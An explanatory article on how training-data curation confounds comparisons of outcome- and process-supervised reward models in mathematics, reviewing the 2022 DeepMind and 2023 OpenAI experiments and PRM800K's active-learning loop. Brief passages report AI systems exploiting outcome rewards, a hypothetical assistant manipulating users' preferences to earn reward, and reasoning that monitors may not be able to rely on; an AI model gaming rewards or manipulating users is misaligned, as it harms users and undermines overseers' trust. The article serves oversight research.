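# How data curation distorts comparisons between oversight methods

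## Step-by-step labels, final-answer labels and how reward models are compared

In AI research, an oversight method is a way of judging what an AI model produces, so that its developers can train it to do good work and catch bad work. The judge can be a person, a computer program or a second AI model. To find out which method works best, researchers usually train one model under each method and measure which model does better. These comparisons are hard to interpret because each method tends to come with its own training data, which somebody chose, filtered and labelled to suit it. The better result may owe as much to that curation as to the method.

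The clearest case is mathematics, where a language model usually writes out its solution as a series of steps ending in an answer. A supervisor can give the whole solution one label for whether it is correct, which is called outcome supervision, or label each step, which is called process supervision.

### One solution under both kinds of label

Suppose a school buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils, gives 3 pencils to each of its 14 pupils and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. How much money does the sale bring in? The answer is 36 dollars. A model might write the four steps below, with a mistake in the third, where 60 − 42 should equal 18.

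| Step | The model's working | Process labels | Outcome label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 12 = 60 pencils bought | correct | |
| 2 | 14 × 3 = 42 pencils given away | correct | |
| 3 | 60 − 42 = 28 pencils left | incorrect | |
| 4 | 28 × 2 = 56 dollars | none | incorrect (whole solution) |

A program can produce the outcome label by comparing the last line, 56, with the reference answer, 36, so nobody needs to read the working. Outcome labels in mathematics usually come from this kind of check. The process labels are more informative because they show where the solution went wrong, but somebody has to read the steps to supply them.

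Step 4 is hard to label because the multiplication is right but uses a wrong number. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), the first broad comparison of the two approaches on a task in ordinary language, asked annotators only for the first major mistake and counted every step from there on as incorrect. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the best-known comparison, from OpenAI, stopped labelling at the first wrong step, as the table does. This was meant to make the comparison between process and outcome supervision fairer. On a correct solution, both kinds of supervision give the same information, that every step is right. On a wrong one, the outcome label shows only that there is a mistake somewhere, while the process labels also show where it is. Labelling steps beyond the first mistake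 would have increased the advantage of process supervision.

A single step is also not always clearly correct or incorrect. Lightman and colleagues let their labellers mark a step as neutral, for instance when it was technically valid but a poor suggestion, and put off deciding whether neutral steps should count as good or bad.

### Generators, reward models and best-of-N

The labels are used to train a reward model, which scores another model's outputs so that developers can select or reinforce the good ones. The model that writes the solutions is called the generator. A reward model trained with outcome supervision is called an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM), and one trained with process supervision is called a process-supervised reward model (PRM). These terms are now used a little more loosely. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes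 the two by whether they score a whole response or a single step, and its ORMs include models trained on human preferences between complete answers. For comparing methods of supervision, the relevant distinction is which labels were used in training.

The standard set-up goes back to Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, also from OpenAI. They wrote 8,500 grade-school word problems, called GSM8K, and trained a generator briefly on the training portion. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained a reward model (which they called a "verifier") to predict the mark. For each test problem they sampled 100 new solutions and returned the one with the highest score. The gain was about the same as from making the generator 30 times larger.

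That last stage is best-of-N, in which the reward model picks one of N sampled solutions and the experimenters grade the pick, usually by its final answer. A reward model's result is the share of problems on which its pick is right. The generator limits this share. Suppose the generator solves a problem on 20% of its attempts and N is 10. A random pick would be right 20% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and no reward model can do better than that, because it can only choose among the sampled solutions.

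A fair comparison of two reward models uses the same generator for both. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so a difference in generators could easily outweigh any effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues used one fixed generator at each of the two model sizes they studied. The number of samples per problem, N, also matters. With the smaller of Cobbe and colleagues' main models, results improved up to about 400 samples and then began to fall. They thought the likely cause was that a wide enough search turns up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

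Majority voting is a baseline for best-of-N that uses the same N solutions but no trained judge. It picks the most common final answer and ignores the working. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique, based on the intuition that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones. With 40 samples per problem, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. It works only where answers come from a fixed set and a program can tell whether two of them match. Within that limit it is a demanding baseline, and a reward model that cannot beat it has not justified the cost of its labels, since majority voting needs none.

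The two procedures can disagree. Say the generator writes five solutions to the pencil problem, and a reward model scores them as follows:

| Solution | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 0.9 |
| B | 36 | 0.7 |
| C | 56 | 0.4 |
| D | 56 | 0.3 |
| E | 56 | 0.2 |

Majority voting returns 56, by three votes to two. Best-of-5 returns solution A, which is correct. A hybrid method adds up the scores of the solutions that give each answer, and it picks 36, with a total of 1.6 against 0.9 for 56. Uesato and colleagues used this weighted vote by default when selecting with a reward model, after finding it slightly better than taking the top-scoring solution. Lightman and colleagues tried it and saw no noticeable gain.

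### How each reward model scores a solution

An ORM reads a solution and, at the final token (the last word or fragment of a word), scores it with the probability that the whole solution is correct. During training, the ORM makes a prediction after every token, and the target is the same for every token in a solution. For the pencil solution, the target is "incorrect" throughout, including over steps 1 and 2, which are fine. The ORM has to use many such examples to work out where solutions tend to go wrong. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and Lightman and colleagues think step labels help mainly by making it easier.

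A PRM outputs a probability for each step, and these must be combined into one score for the solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, so the score is the estimated probability that every step is correct. This means one doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. If a PRM gives the three steps of a solution 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the score is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.342. Another solution with 0.90 at each of three steps scores 0.729 and ranks higher.

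Multiplying step probabilities also penalizes long solutions slightly, because every extra step adds another factor below one. A solution with eight steps at 0.90 each scores 0.43, while one with three steps at 0.95, 0.95 and 0.60 scores 0.54, so the short solution wins even though it contains by far the weakest step. Scoring each solution by its lowest step probability would reverse the order. The choice hardly mattered in the OpenAI experiment. The product gave 78.2% and the minimum 77.6% when neutral steps counted as correct, and the product gave 77.4% and the minimum 77.8% when they counted as incorrect. But the scoring rule is one more setting that can differ between the two sides of a comparison. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which compares several PRMs by best-of-N on 500 competition-style problems, uses the product for some PRMs and the minimum for others. For those scored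 by the minimum, it follows the papers that introduced them.

A reward model may learn something different from what its training labels measure. When Uesato and colleagues checked their ORM step by step, its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than computing the answer internally, and warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a correct answer.

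### Why the choice matters for oversight

Final-answer checking does occasionally mark a solution correct when its reasoning is wrong. Uesato and colleagues give an example in which a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the problem asks how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly gets 6 masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies by 2 to get the right answer, 12. Final-answer checking marks this solution correct (a false positive), and training on that mark rewards the faulty step along with the answer. A person labelling the steps would have marked the second sentence wrong.

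This worry extends to AI systems more generally. Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision directly rewards a line of reasoning that people endorse, whereas outcome supervision uses results as a proxy for good behaviour, which a model can learn to exploit. Uesato and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant trained to maximise its users' satisfaction, which might learn to nudge users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judged each action on its merits, an action would earn no reward from later changes in the users' preferences.

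Process supervision, however, requires people who understand the steps they judge. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layout, where a program can measure a chip's area and power consumption, but judging the individual design decisions takes an expert. Their rule of thumb is to use outcomes where success can be measured reliably and completely, and process feedback elsewhere.

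Developers have mostly used final-answer labels, which are cheaper. Reinforcement learning on final answers, which strengthens whatever reasoning led to a correct result, is now a standard part of training language models. It has been very effective at raising final-answer accuracy. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that within a year it took models from poor results to near-perfect scores in competitions such as AIME, an American contest with numerical answers. The paper also points out that a model can reach a correct answer through flawed logic or lucky errors, and that the method doesn't work for proving theorems, where there is no final number to check.

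In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 tasks with outcome rewards. Before and after training, they cut the model's written reasoning short at successive points to measure how much its answer depended on that reasoning. They also measured whether a second model could recover the answer from the reasoning alone. Accuracy improved, but dependence on the reasoning fell on 19 tasks and recoverability fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy increased by more than 50 points. On many of the other tasks, the model seems to have settled on its answer before writing any reasoning.

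This bears on safety because some researchers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that pure outcome training only pressures the reasoning to help produce a correct answer, while process supervision shapes the reasoning directly, and that how this affects the reasoning's usefulness to a monitor still needs study. The safety case for step labels is therefore plausible but not settled. Developers will adopt step labels more readily if they also produce better models, so comparisons between step labels and final-answer labels matter in practice.

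### Two questions a contest can answer

Suppose two neighbours disagree about whose bread recipe is better. Each bakes the best loaf they can at home, with their own flour and oven, and a panel of friends prefers the first loaf. The recipe may be the reason, but so may the flour or the oven. The flour and oven are confounds, which are differences between the two arms of an experiment, other than the one under study, that could explain the result. The neighbours made a whole-pipeline comparison, in which each method uses its own best data, labels and settings. If they had baked both recipes with the same flour in the same oven, it would have been a matched comparison, in which only the factor under study differs.

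Comparing whole pipelines is a good way to choose which finished reward model to use, but a poor guide to which labelling method to adopt in a different pipeline.

In 1967, the French statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch named this distinction in medicine, separating "explanatory" from "pragmatic" trials. Their example, as retold in the James Lind Library's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*, is a drug that patients take for 30 days to make a cancer more sensitive to radiotherapy. The comparison group gets radiotherapy alone. In an explanatory trial, the comparison patients wait until day 31, so both groups have radiotherapy at the same point and the drug is the only difference. In a pragmatic trial, they start at once, as they would in an ordinary hospital, so the trial compares two realistic treatments, one of which includes a month's delay. *Psychedelic-assisted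 therapy as a complex intervention* (Muthumaraswamy, Baggott and colleagues, 2025) explains that the explanatory trial tests whether the drug works, while the pragmatic trial measures how much difference it makes in real treatment. The two trials could give opposite results if the drug helps a little and the delay does more harm.

The example also shows that matching involves a choice. The doctors can equalise the date of the radiotherapy or the date on which treatment begins, but not both. The same problem arises with labels. If an ORM and a PRM are given the same number of solutions, the PRM receives more information about each wrong one. Matching their labelling budgets instead allows the ORM to have far more solutions, because its labels cost almost nothing.

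Armitage (1998), in *Attitudes in Clinical Trials*, thought that explanatory and pragmatic aims were likely to coexist and compete within any one trial, because investigators hope both to learn about mechanisms and to choose between treatments. Research on oversight has similar competing aims. A laboratory wants to build the best reward model it can, and it also wants to know which kind of supervision is responsible for the model's performance. In 2023 OpenAI's PRM beat its ORM, but OpenAI had trained each model on the data it thought best for that model, so some of the PRM's advantage may have come from its data.

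## What differed besides the labels in the 2022 and 2023 experiments

In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that step labels and final-answer labels produced almost equally accurate reward models. Six months later, Lightman and colleagues found that step labels did clearly better. In both experiments, the two reward models differed in much more than the kind of label they learned from, so the results may not conflict.

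| | 2022 ORM | 2022 PRM | 2023 ORM | 2023 PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | GSM8K | GSM8K | MATH | MATH |
| Training problems | 7,118 | 530 | about 12,000 | about 12,000 |
| Solutions | about 683,000 | 1,560 | about 1.2 million | 75,000 |
| Labels | about 683,000 | 9,856 | about 1.2 million | 800,000 |
| Choice of solutions | random samples | only from problems the majority vote got wrong | random samples | mostly convincing wrong answers |
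| Labeller | program | people | program | people |
| Starting point | fine-tuned generator | finished ORM | maths-trained language model | maths-trained language model |

### The 2022 experiment

Uesato and colleagues made a generator by fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K's worked solutions. To train the ORM, they sampled 96 solutions to each of 7,118 problems and had a program check the final answers.

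The PRM needed human annotators, and the budget for them was small, so the team asked for labels on only three solutions per problem, and only for problems where the generator's majority vote was wrong. This concentrated the labelling on hard problems, while three attempts at each one still gave a mix of right and wrong solutions. The team also cleaned the PRM's data. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the qualifying test for annotators, and the team later discarded the work of four whose labels differed too often from other people's. It also dropped problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous. The paper describes no such cleaning for the ORM's data.

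Each reward model then chose among 96 solutions to each test problem, all from the same generator. The ORM's final-answer error was 14.8% and the PRM's was 14.1%, compared with 22.3% for majority voting. The paper gives no range for these figures, but the 0.7-point gap between the two reward models amounts to about nine of the 1,319 test problems.

The team also measured trace error, which is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. It was 4.4% for the ORM and 3.5% for the PRM. Annotators read 200 solutions per model, so the difference is about two solutions. They often disagreed about which solutions contained an error. If an error counts only when both annotators see one, the ORM's rate is 0.6% and the PRM's is 0.5%. If one annotator is enough, the rates are 8.3% and 6.5%. The annotators gave the same verdict on 87% of solutions, but they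 would often have agreed by chance because most solutions were sound. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34.

In other tests from the same paper, the ORM came out slightly ahead, which made the 2022 comparison a tie overall. The team trained the generator further on work that each reward model had selected. With the ORM, final-answer error fell to 12.7% and trace error to 3.4%. With the PRM, they fell to 12.9% and 3.8%. This comparison was also confounded, because the ORM chose among 96 complete solutions while the PRM chose among 96 candidates for each successive step. On pre-algebra problems from MATH, a harder benchmark that neither reward model had trained on, the ORM's picks were wrong 65.4% of the time and the PRM's 67.7%.

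### Starting the PRM from the ORM

The tie is less surprising given that the PRM started from the finished ORM's weights, the numbers that a neural network adjusts as it learns. Uesato and colleagues did this because 1,560 solutions is a small training set for a large model. They also cut the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves those weights, to a twentieth of the ORM's. The PRM therefore started with what the ORM had learned from some 683,000 outcome labels, so the experiment in effect compared outcome labels with the same outcome labels plus a small number of step labels.

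Later work suggests that this head start helps. *Athena* (2025), which trains reward models for problems that combine images and text, found that PRMs improved when they started from an ORM trained on a large set of outcome labels. The paper likens the outcome stage to pre-training and the step stage to fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples.

*AutoPSV* (2024) shows that much of a process-style reward model's ability can come from outcome labels. It trained a verifier on final answers, used that verifier to label steps, and trained a second verifier on those labels. On GSM8K, with three generators, the second verifier picked a correct solution 59.1%, 71.4% and 83.7% of the time, compared with 60.7%, 74.1% and 85.0% for the outcome verifier and 50.0%, 69.1% and 81.3% for majority voting. The second verifier kept much of the first one's advantage over voting without any hand-labelled steps.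 In the 2022 experiment, what the ORM had learned was passed to the PRM more directly, through the ORM's weights.

Uesato and colleagues do not report two training runs that would have helped to isolate the effect of the step labels. One is a PRM that starts from the generator and is trained only on the 1,560 solutions. The other is an ORM trained further on those solutions with final-answer labels.

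### The 2023 experiment

Lightman and colleagues used MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and moved 4,500 of its test problems into the training set, leaving 500 for testing. They trained their PRM on PRM800K, a dataset of human step labels on 75,000 solutions. The procedure they used to choose these solutions favoured convincing wrong answers. They trained their ORM on 100 random samples per problem, none of which were in PRM800K. The training schedules also differed slightly, with one pass through the data for the ORM and two for the PRM.

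"Let's Verify Step by Step" (2023) tested both reward models on MATH, with 1,860 solutions per problem, and on questions from recent American school exams and mathematics contests, with 100 solutions per problem.

| Test | Problems | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 72.4% | 78.2% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
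| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All later exams | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The PRM's lead on MATH is 5.8 points, or 29 of 500 problems. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The published graph shows how much the scores vary with the solutions sampled, but not how much they would vary with a different set of 500 problems.

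The exams came out after OpenAI had assembled the model's pre-training data, so the model cannot have memorised them. The PRM led by even more on the exams than on MATH, which makes it unlikely that leaked test problems explain its success on MATH. But OpenAI used the same two reward models in both tests, so any advantage the PRM got from its training set carried over to the exams.

The 2023 ORM scored surprisingly low. It did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams and beat it by only 2.8 points on MATH. It removed about 9% of majority voting's errors on MATH, whereas the 2022 ORM removed about a third of majority voting's errors on GSM8K. The benchmarks, generators and numbers of samples differ too much for a direct comparison. But the size of the PRM's lead depends on how good the ORM is, and this ORM added little to majority voting, which needs no labels.

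Lightman and colleagues acknowledged that the two training sets were "not directly comparable". They didn't train the ORM on PRM800K's solutions alone because so many were wrong. They also tried training an ORM on a mix of PRM800K's solutions and random samples, but it was no better. This suggests that the ORM wasn't held back just by lacking the PRM's solutions, but leaves open whether the PRM would have done as well without them.

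### What counts as equal data

Giving both reward models the same amount of data would require choosing whether to measure it in solutions, labels or human labour. The 2023 ORM had 16 times as many solutions as the PRM but only 1.5 times as many labels, because PRM800K has about 11 labels per solution. The PRM's data took far more human labour, because a program produced the ORM's labels. The gaps in solutions and labels were larger in 2022, when the ORM had about 440 times as many solutions and 70 times as many labels, leaving aside what the PRM inherited.

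Labelling the steps took a lot of time. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) assumes, as a low estimate, five seconds per step label, or about 1,100 hours for 800,000 labels. The true figure may be several times higher. In one sample record published with PRM800K, a labeller spent 278 seconds on a solution and rated seven candidate steps, or about 40 seconds per step. At that pace the dataset would take nearly 9,000 hours, although a single record may not be typical.

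Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first wrong step both to limit the extra information that the PRM received and because of the cost of labelling. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the first mistake is in step 4. A person labelling each step stops after reading step 4. A person who has no answer key and only judges whether the whole solution is correct also stops there. If there is no mistake, both read all ten steps. They read about the same amount in each case, but the first person produces four or ten labels and the second produces one.

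When people must judge correctness by reading, labeling the same number of solutions for a PRM and an ORM costs roughly the same. In mathematics with an answer key, the costs differ because the ORM's solutions can be checked automatically. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore want to know how the PRM compares with an ORM trained on as many automatically checked solutions as are useful. Lightman and colleagues expected easy answer checks to be rarer in more complex domains. In those domains, comparing models trained on equal numbers of solutions is more relevant.

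No single quantity is the right one to equalise, so it helps to compare methods at several amounts of training data. *ToolComp* (2025), which studies models that call tools such as a search engine or calculator, trained both an ORM and a PRM on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of its training data. This design shows how much each kind of reward model gains from more data, so readers can compare the two at the amount that matters to them.

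### Splitting a ten-point win

When two pipelines differ in several ways at once, it is difficult to tell how many points each difference contributed. Suppose, as an invented example, that an ORM trained on 100,000 random solutions scores 60 and a PRM trained on 10,000 specially selected solutions scores 70. A whole-pipeline comparison would provide only these two results. Now suppose somebody also trains the three models in between.

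| Labels | Choice of solutions | Number of solutions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | random | 100,000 | 60 |
| Outcome | random | 10,000 | 56 |
| Outcome | selected | 10,000 | 50 |
| Step | random | 10,000 | 62 |
| Step | selected | 10,000 | 70 |

Cutting the number of solutions costs the ORM 4 points, so the quantity effect is −4. The rest of the path from 56 to 70 can go two ways. If the labels change first, the score rises from 56 to 62, and selection then takes it to 70. The label effect is 6 points and the selection effect is 8. If selection comes first, the score drops from 56 to 50, because the selected solutions are a poor training set for an ORM, and the step labels then raise it to 70. Now the label effect is 20 points and the selection effect is −6. Both accounts add up to the same ten-point win:

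−4 + 6 + 8 = 10

−4 − 6 + 20 = 10

The two answers differ because selection helps one kind of reward model and hurts the other. A developer would gain 6 points from switching to step labels with random solutions and 20 points with selected ones, so the average label effect of 13 points doesn't describe either case.

Without the three middle rows, we couldn't tell whether step labels helped or hurt. If the PRM with random solutions had scored 55 instead of 62, the first and last rows would be the same, but step labels would have slightly lowered the score on random data, and the whole gain would have come from selection.

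The 2023 experiment's main result, 72.4% for the ORM against 78.2% for the PRM, corresponds to the first and last rows. The ORM was trained on more solutions, which should have helped it if it had any effect, though perhaps only slightly, since a model trained on a million solutions may gain little from more. The choice of solutions probably favoured the PRM. The likely directions of these effects aren't enough to work out their net effect, so the 5.8-point gap could overstate or understate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues then trained small models on shared solutions, with a large model supplying the labels, to fill in some of the missing rows.

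### Can scale explain the disagreement?

Lightman and colleagues argue that the 2022 experiment found a tie because it compared a little process supervision with a lot of outcome supervision. In their small-model runs, a PRM trained on a few labelled solutions does about as well as an ORM trained on many, and outperforms it as the PRM's data grows.

That summary fits only if we ignore that the 2022 PRM started from the trained ORM. The PRM had therefore learned from the ORM's data as well as its own, slightly more than the ORM had. The small-model trend applies to PRMs trained on step labels alone, not to an ORM that receives some step labels at the end of its training. A simpler explanation for the tie is that the PRM started with the ORM's accuracy and the few step labels changed it little.

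Scale may still explain part of the difference. PRM800K has about 48 times as many labelled solutions as the 2022 set and about 81 times as many step labels, and that many more labels might well have moved the 2022 PRM further. But the 2022 result would look much the same whether or not the trend was real, so it is not independent evidence for the trend. The experiments also differ in their base models and in the difficulty of their problems. On GSM8K, the ORM's judgements already mostly matched human step labels, so the step labels could add less.

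A direct test would keep the step labels fixed and vary the amount of outcome data. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) includes an experiment of this kind, which varies the ratio of step-labelled to outcome-labelled examples within each training batch. In 2022, the mixture was instead a by-product of a small budget.

A theoretical result also suggests that outcome data can make up for the lack of step labels. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that a learner can convert a dataset with only a total reward for each attempt into one with a reward for each step, with some added error. That error grows with state-action concentrability, a quantity that is large when the dataset rarely covers the situations and choices that a model will later meet. The result applies to an idealised form of reinforcement learning and does not guarantee that training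 a real ORM will find the right step rewards. But it suggests that the number of outcome labels needed depends on which solutions are labelled, so quantity and selection are hard to study separately.

### Choosing a reward model or choosing a kind of label

If the 2023 experiment is read as a comparison of whole pipelines, the PRM is clearly the better choice for anyone who has OpenAI's generator and both finished reward models. It picked more correct solutions on MATH and on all the later exams. The result also shows that a reward model built on human step labels can beat a serious attempt to build one on final answers, even when success is measured by final answers, which was not obvious after the 2022 tie.

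But if the 2023 PRM owed much of its lead to selection, a team that bought step labels for random solutions might see a smaller gain than it expected. People who repeat the result tend to leave out this caveat. The announcement, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), credits the better performance to process supervision and doesn't mention that the reward models had different training sets. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which presents datasets of flawed reasoning for research on oversight, cites the 78% as evidence that step feedback "significantly outperformed" outcome feedback, and it doesn't mention the difference in data either. Lightman and colleagues were more careful in the original paper, where they write that the large-scale result "alone paints an incomplete picture".

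In its announcement, OpenAI also concluded from the comparison that process supervision has a negative "alignment tax" in mathematics. An alignment tax is the performance that developers give up when they choose a safer method, so a negative tax means that the safer method also performs better. This is true of the two finished reward models' accuracy, but it leaves out the human labour that only the PRM required. Another laboratory could count on the same gain only if it came from the step labels themselves, since a gain from choosing the solutions well might also be available, in some form, to developers who use final-answer labels.

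## How choosing which solutions to label favours one method

Step labels from people are expensive, so OpenAI did not want to collect them for solutions with obvious mistakes. It used active learning, in which a model selects the examples worth labelling. This made good use of the labellers' time, but the selected solutions were much better suited to training a process reward model (PRM) than an outcome reward model (ORM).

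### The selection loop behind PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues collected the labels in two phases. In the first, which supplied about 5% of them, labellers rated several alternative next steps at each point in a solution. This was slow, and many of the alternatives were nearly the same. The second phase supplied the rest, over ten rounds that each worked like this:

1. The generator wrote N solutions to each problem.
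2. A program checked the final answers and kept the solutions that got them wrong.
3. The current best PRM scored those solutions.
4. The K highest-scoring ones went to the labellers, who marked each step up to the first wrong one.
5. The team retrained the PRM on all the labels so far and used it in the next round.

The team tried selecting the top K solutions for each problem and also the top K across the whole dataset. The second method gave some problems more solutions than others.

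A wrong final answer means that at least one step is wrong, and a high score means that the PRM failed to detect it. Suppose the PRM gives the four steps of a solution probabilities of 0.95, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.94 of being correct, which multiply to a score of 0.83, but the final answer is wrong. A labeller then marks the third step as wrong. The PRM had given that label a probability of 0.04, so the label gives the PRM −log₂ 0.04, or 4.6 bits, of new information. If the PRM had already given the step a 95% chance of being wrong, the same label would have given it 0.07 bits.

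The loop left the dataset with this balance:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that end correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| Correct steps | 58.6% | 74.1% | 73.1% |

Phase 2 has some correct solutions because the researchers added a few by hand and the automatic grading made errors. Each phase 2 solution has about 11 labels, with at most one step marked wrong, so wrong steps can make up only about a tenth of the labels. Most of the other steps not counted as correct must be neutral.

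Human labels cost too much for OpenAI to test the loop against random selection at full scale. In a small-scale simulation, Lightman and colleagues estimated that a similar selection rule made step labels 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection did. Retraining the selecting model between rounds, as the full loop did, was unstable in the simulation and didn't improve the results further.

### How much each kind of label adds

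Each selected solution was chosen because its final answer was wrong, so its outcome label was known before anybody read the solution and adds no information. The location of the first mistake was still unknown. If that mistake is equally likely to be at any step of a ten-step solution, finding it provides log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information. The true figure is lower because real mistakes are more likely at some steps than others.

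Across the whole dataset, the outcome label does vary a little. Its entropy, the average information per label, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of solutions labelled correct. With p at 14.2%, the entropy is 0.59 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. A reward model that called every solution wrong would be right 85.8% of the time.

This imbalance would not necessarily ruin an ORM. Best-of-N depends only on how the reward model ranks solutions to the same problem, so an ORM that scored them all too low by the same amount would still pick the same ones. The shortage of correct solutions is a more serious problem. PRM800K has roughly 10,650 of them for 12,000 problems, so more than a thousand problems must have none, while the average problem has more than five wrong solutions. The wrong solutions are also the ones the PRM rated highest, so an ORM trained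 on them might learn to associate plausible reasoning with the label "incorrect".

A PRM has no such shortage, because a wrong solution usually contains several correct steps before the mistake. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, found that this mixture is valuable. They worked with 565,000 solutions to problems that combine images and text. The step labels were Monte Carlo labels, which come from sampling fresh continuations from a step. A step counted as correct if at least one of 16 continuations reached the right answer. They trained PRMs on three subsets, each a quarter of the data:

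| Subset | Incorrect steps | Rank on a human-labelled test |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with both correct and incorrect steps, topped up at random | 11.0% | 1 |
| Solutions whose steps had the lowest success rates | 12.6% | 2 |
| Random | 3.6% | 3 |

More incorrect steps helped, but the subset with the most incorrect steps came second. Li and colleagues think this is because many of its "correct" labels were wrong, since a bad step can occasionally lead to the right answer by luck. They also show, in a simplified model of training, that the expected learning signal from a label is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability that the step is correct. The signal is greatest when q is 1/2 and zero when q is 0 or 1.

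OpenAI's loop produced many solutions that mixed correct and incorrect steps, but it largely removed the mixture of correct and incorrect solutions that an ORM needs.

PRM800K's balance isn't ideal for step labels either. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that PRMs give too much credit to plausible wrong steps, partly because correct steps dominate their training data. One widely used PRM, Qwen-PRM-7B, recognised 95% of the correct steps in a benchmark but only 31% of the wrong ones. One of the five models they list had the opposite bias, so the problem isn't inevitable.

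Developers can reduce the bias without collecting new labels. *Athena* reports better PRMs after repeating training examples that contain wrong steps. Agrawal and colleagues trained a PRM on pairs of correct and incorrect next steps from the same point in a solution. They took about 26,000 pairs from PRM800K's labels and made many more by using later steps of a solution as incorrect next steps, since those steps would come too early. On the same benchmark, the share of wrong steps that the PRM accepted fell from 69% to 47%.

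### The ORM never got its own hard examples

An ORM trained on PRM800K would need more correct solutions. Adding random samples to provide them did not improve the ORM, but Lightman and colleagues don't report the proportions they used. If they combined PRM800K with the ORM's full training set, PRM800K's solutions made up only 6% of the mixture, so we shouldn't expect them to help or hurt the ORM much.

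The selected solutions were also hard for the PRM, but not necessarily for the ORM. An equivalent loop for the ORM would score new solutions with the current ORM, keep the wrong ones with high scores and the correct ones with low scores, and retrain. This would need no human labels, but OpenAI doesn't report trying it. The 2023 experiment therefore compared a PRM trained largely on its own mistakes with an ORM trained on the generator's solutions without this selection.

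Active selection can also produce more balanced outcome labels. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, sampled 32 solutions per problem from each of three generators. From each set of 32, they kept the two correct and six wrong solutions with the highest uncertainty, calculated from the generator's token probabilities. With a quarter of the solutions correct, an outcome label carries 0.81 bits of information. They used these solutions to train PRMs, but an ORM could learn from the same data.

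It is unclear how much an ORM would gain from active selection. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) developed a selection method for reward models trained on people's preferences between whole responses, and it outperformed other selection methods across several language models and datasets. But *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that actively selecting response pairs to train the generator itself had little or no benefit over random sampling. That paper tested only one selection strategy, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Both papers deal with preferences, so neither directly tests final-answer labels in mathematics. Since an ORM's labels are so easy to get, the main benefit of active selection would be spending more of its training on difficult cases.

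### Data that suits the model that chose it

Training both reward models on PRM800K would have matched their data, but the comparison could still have favoured the PRM, because its earlier versions chose which solutions to label. Active learning researchers have studied a similar problem, in which one model selects a dataset and a different model, the successor, later trains on it.

In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) used one model to select texts for labelling and trained a second model, the successor, on those texts. They tested every pairing of a support vector machine (a simple classifier) and two kinds of neural network on four text-classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Each selecting model started with a small random sample, then repeatedly selected the texts that one of three rules ranked as most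 informative and retrained on their labels. Lowell and colleagues trained each successor separately on the selected texts and on a random sample of the same size, using 10% and 20% of the available texts. They repeated each experiment ten times.

Active learning beat random sampling in 60.9% of the reported results when the same model selected the data and trained on it, but in only 37.5% when the models differed. For example, one of the neural networks, an LSTM, classified 67.2% of film reviews correctly after training on a random fifth of the texts. It scored 67.0% with texts it had selected itself and 65.1% with texts the support vector machine had selected.

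The damage depended on the task. When Lowell and colleagues also tested models that find names of people, places and organisations in text, selected data helped even if another model had chosen it. On one dataset, a model scored 77.6 with random data, 79.1 with data it selected itself and 78.7 with data a neural network selected.

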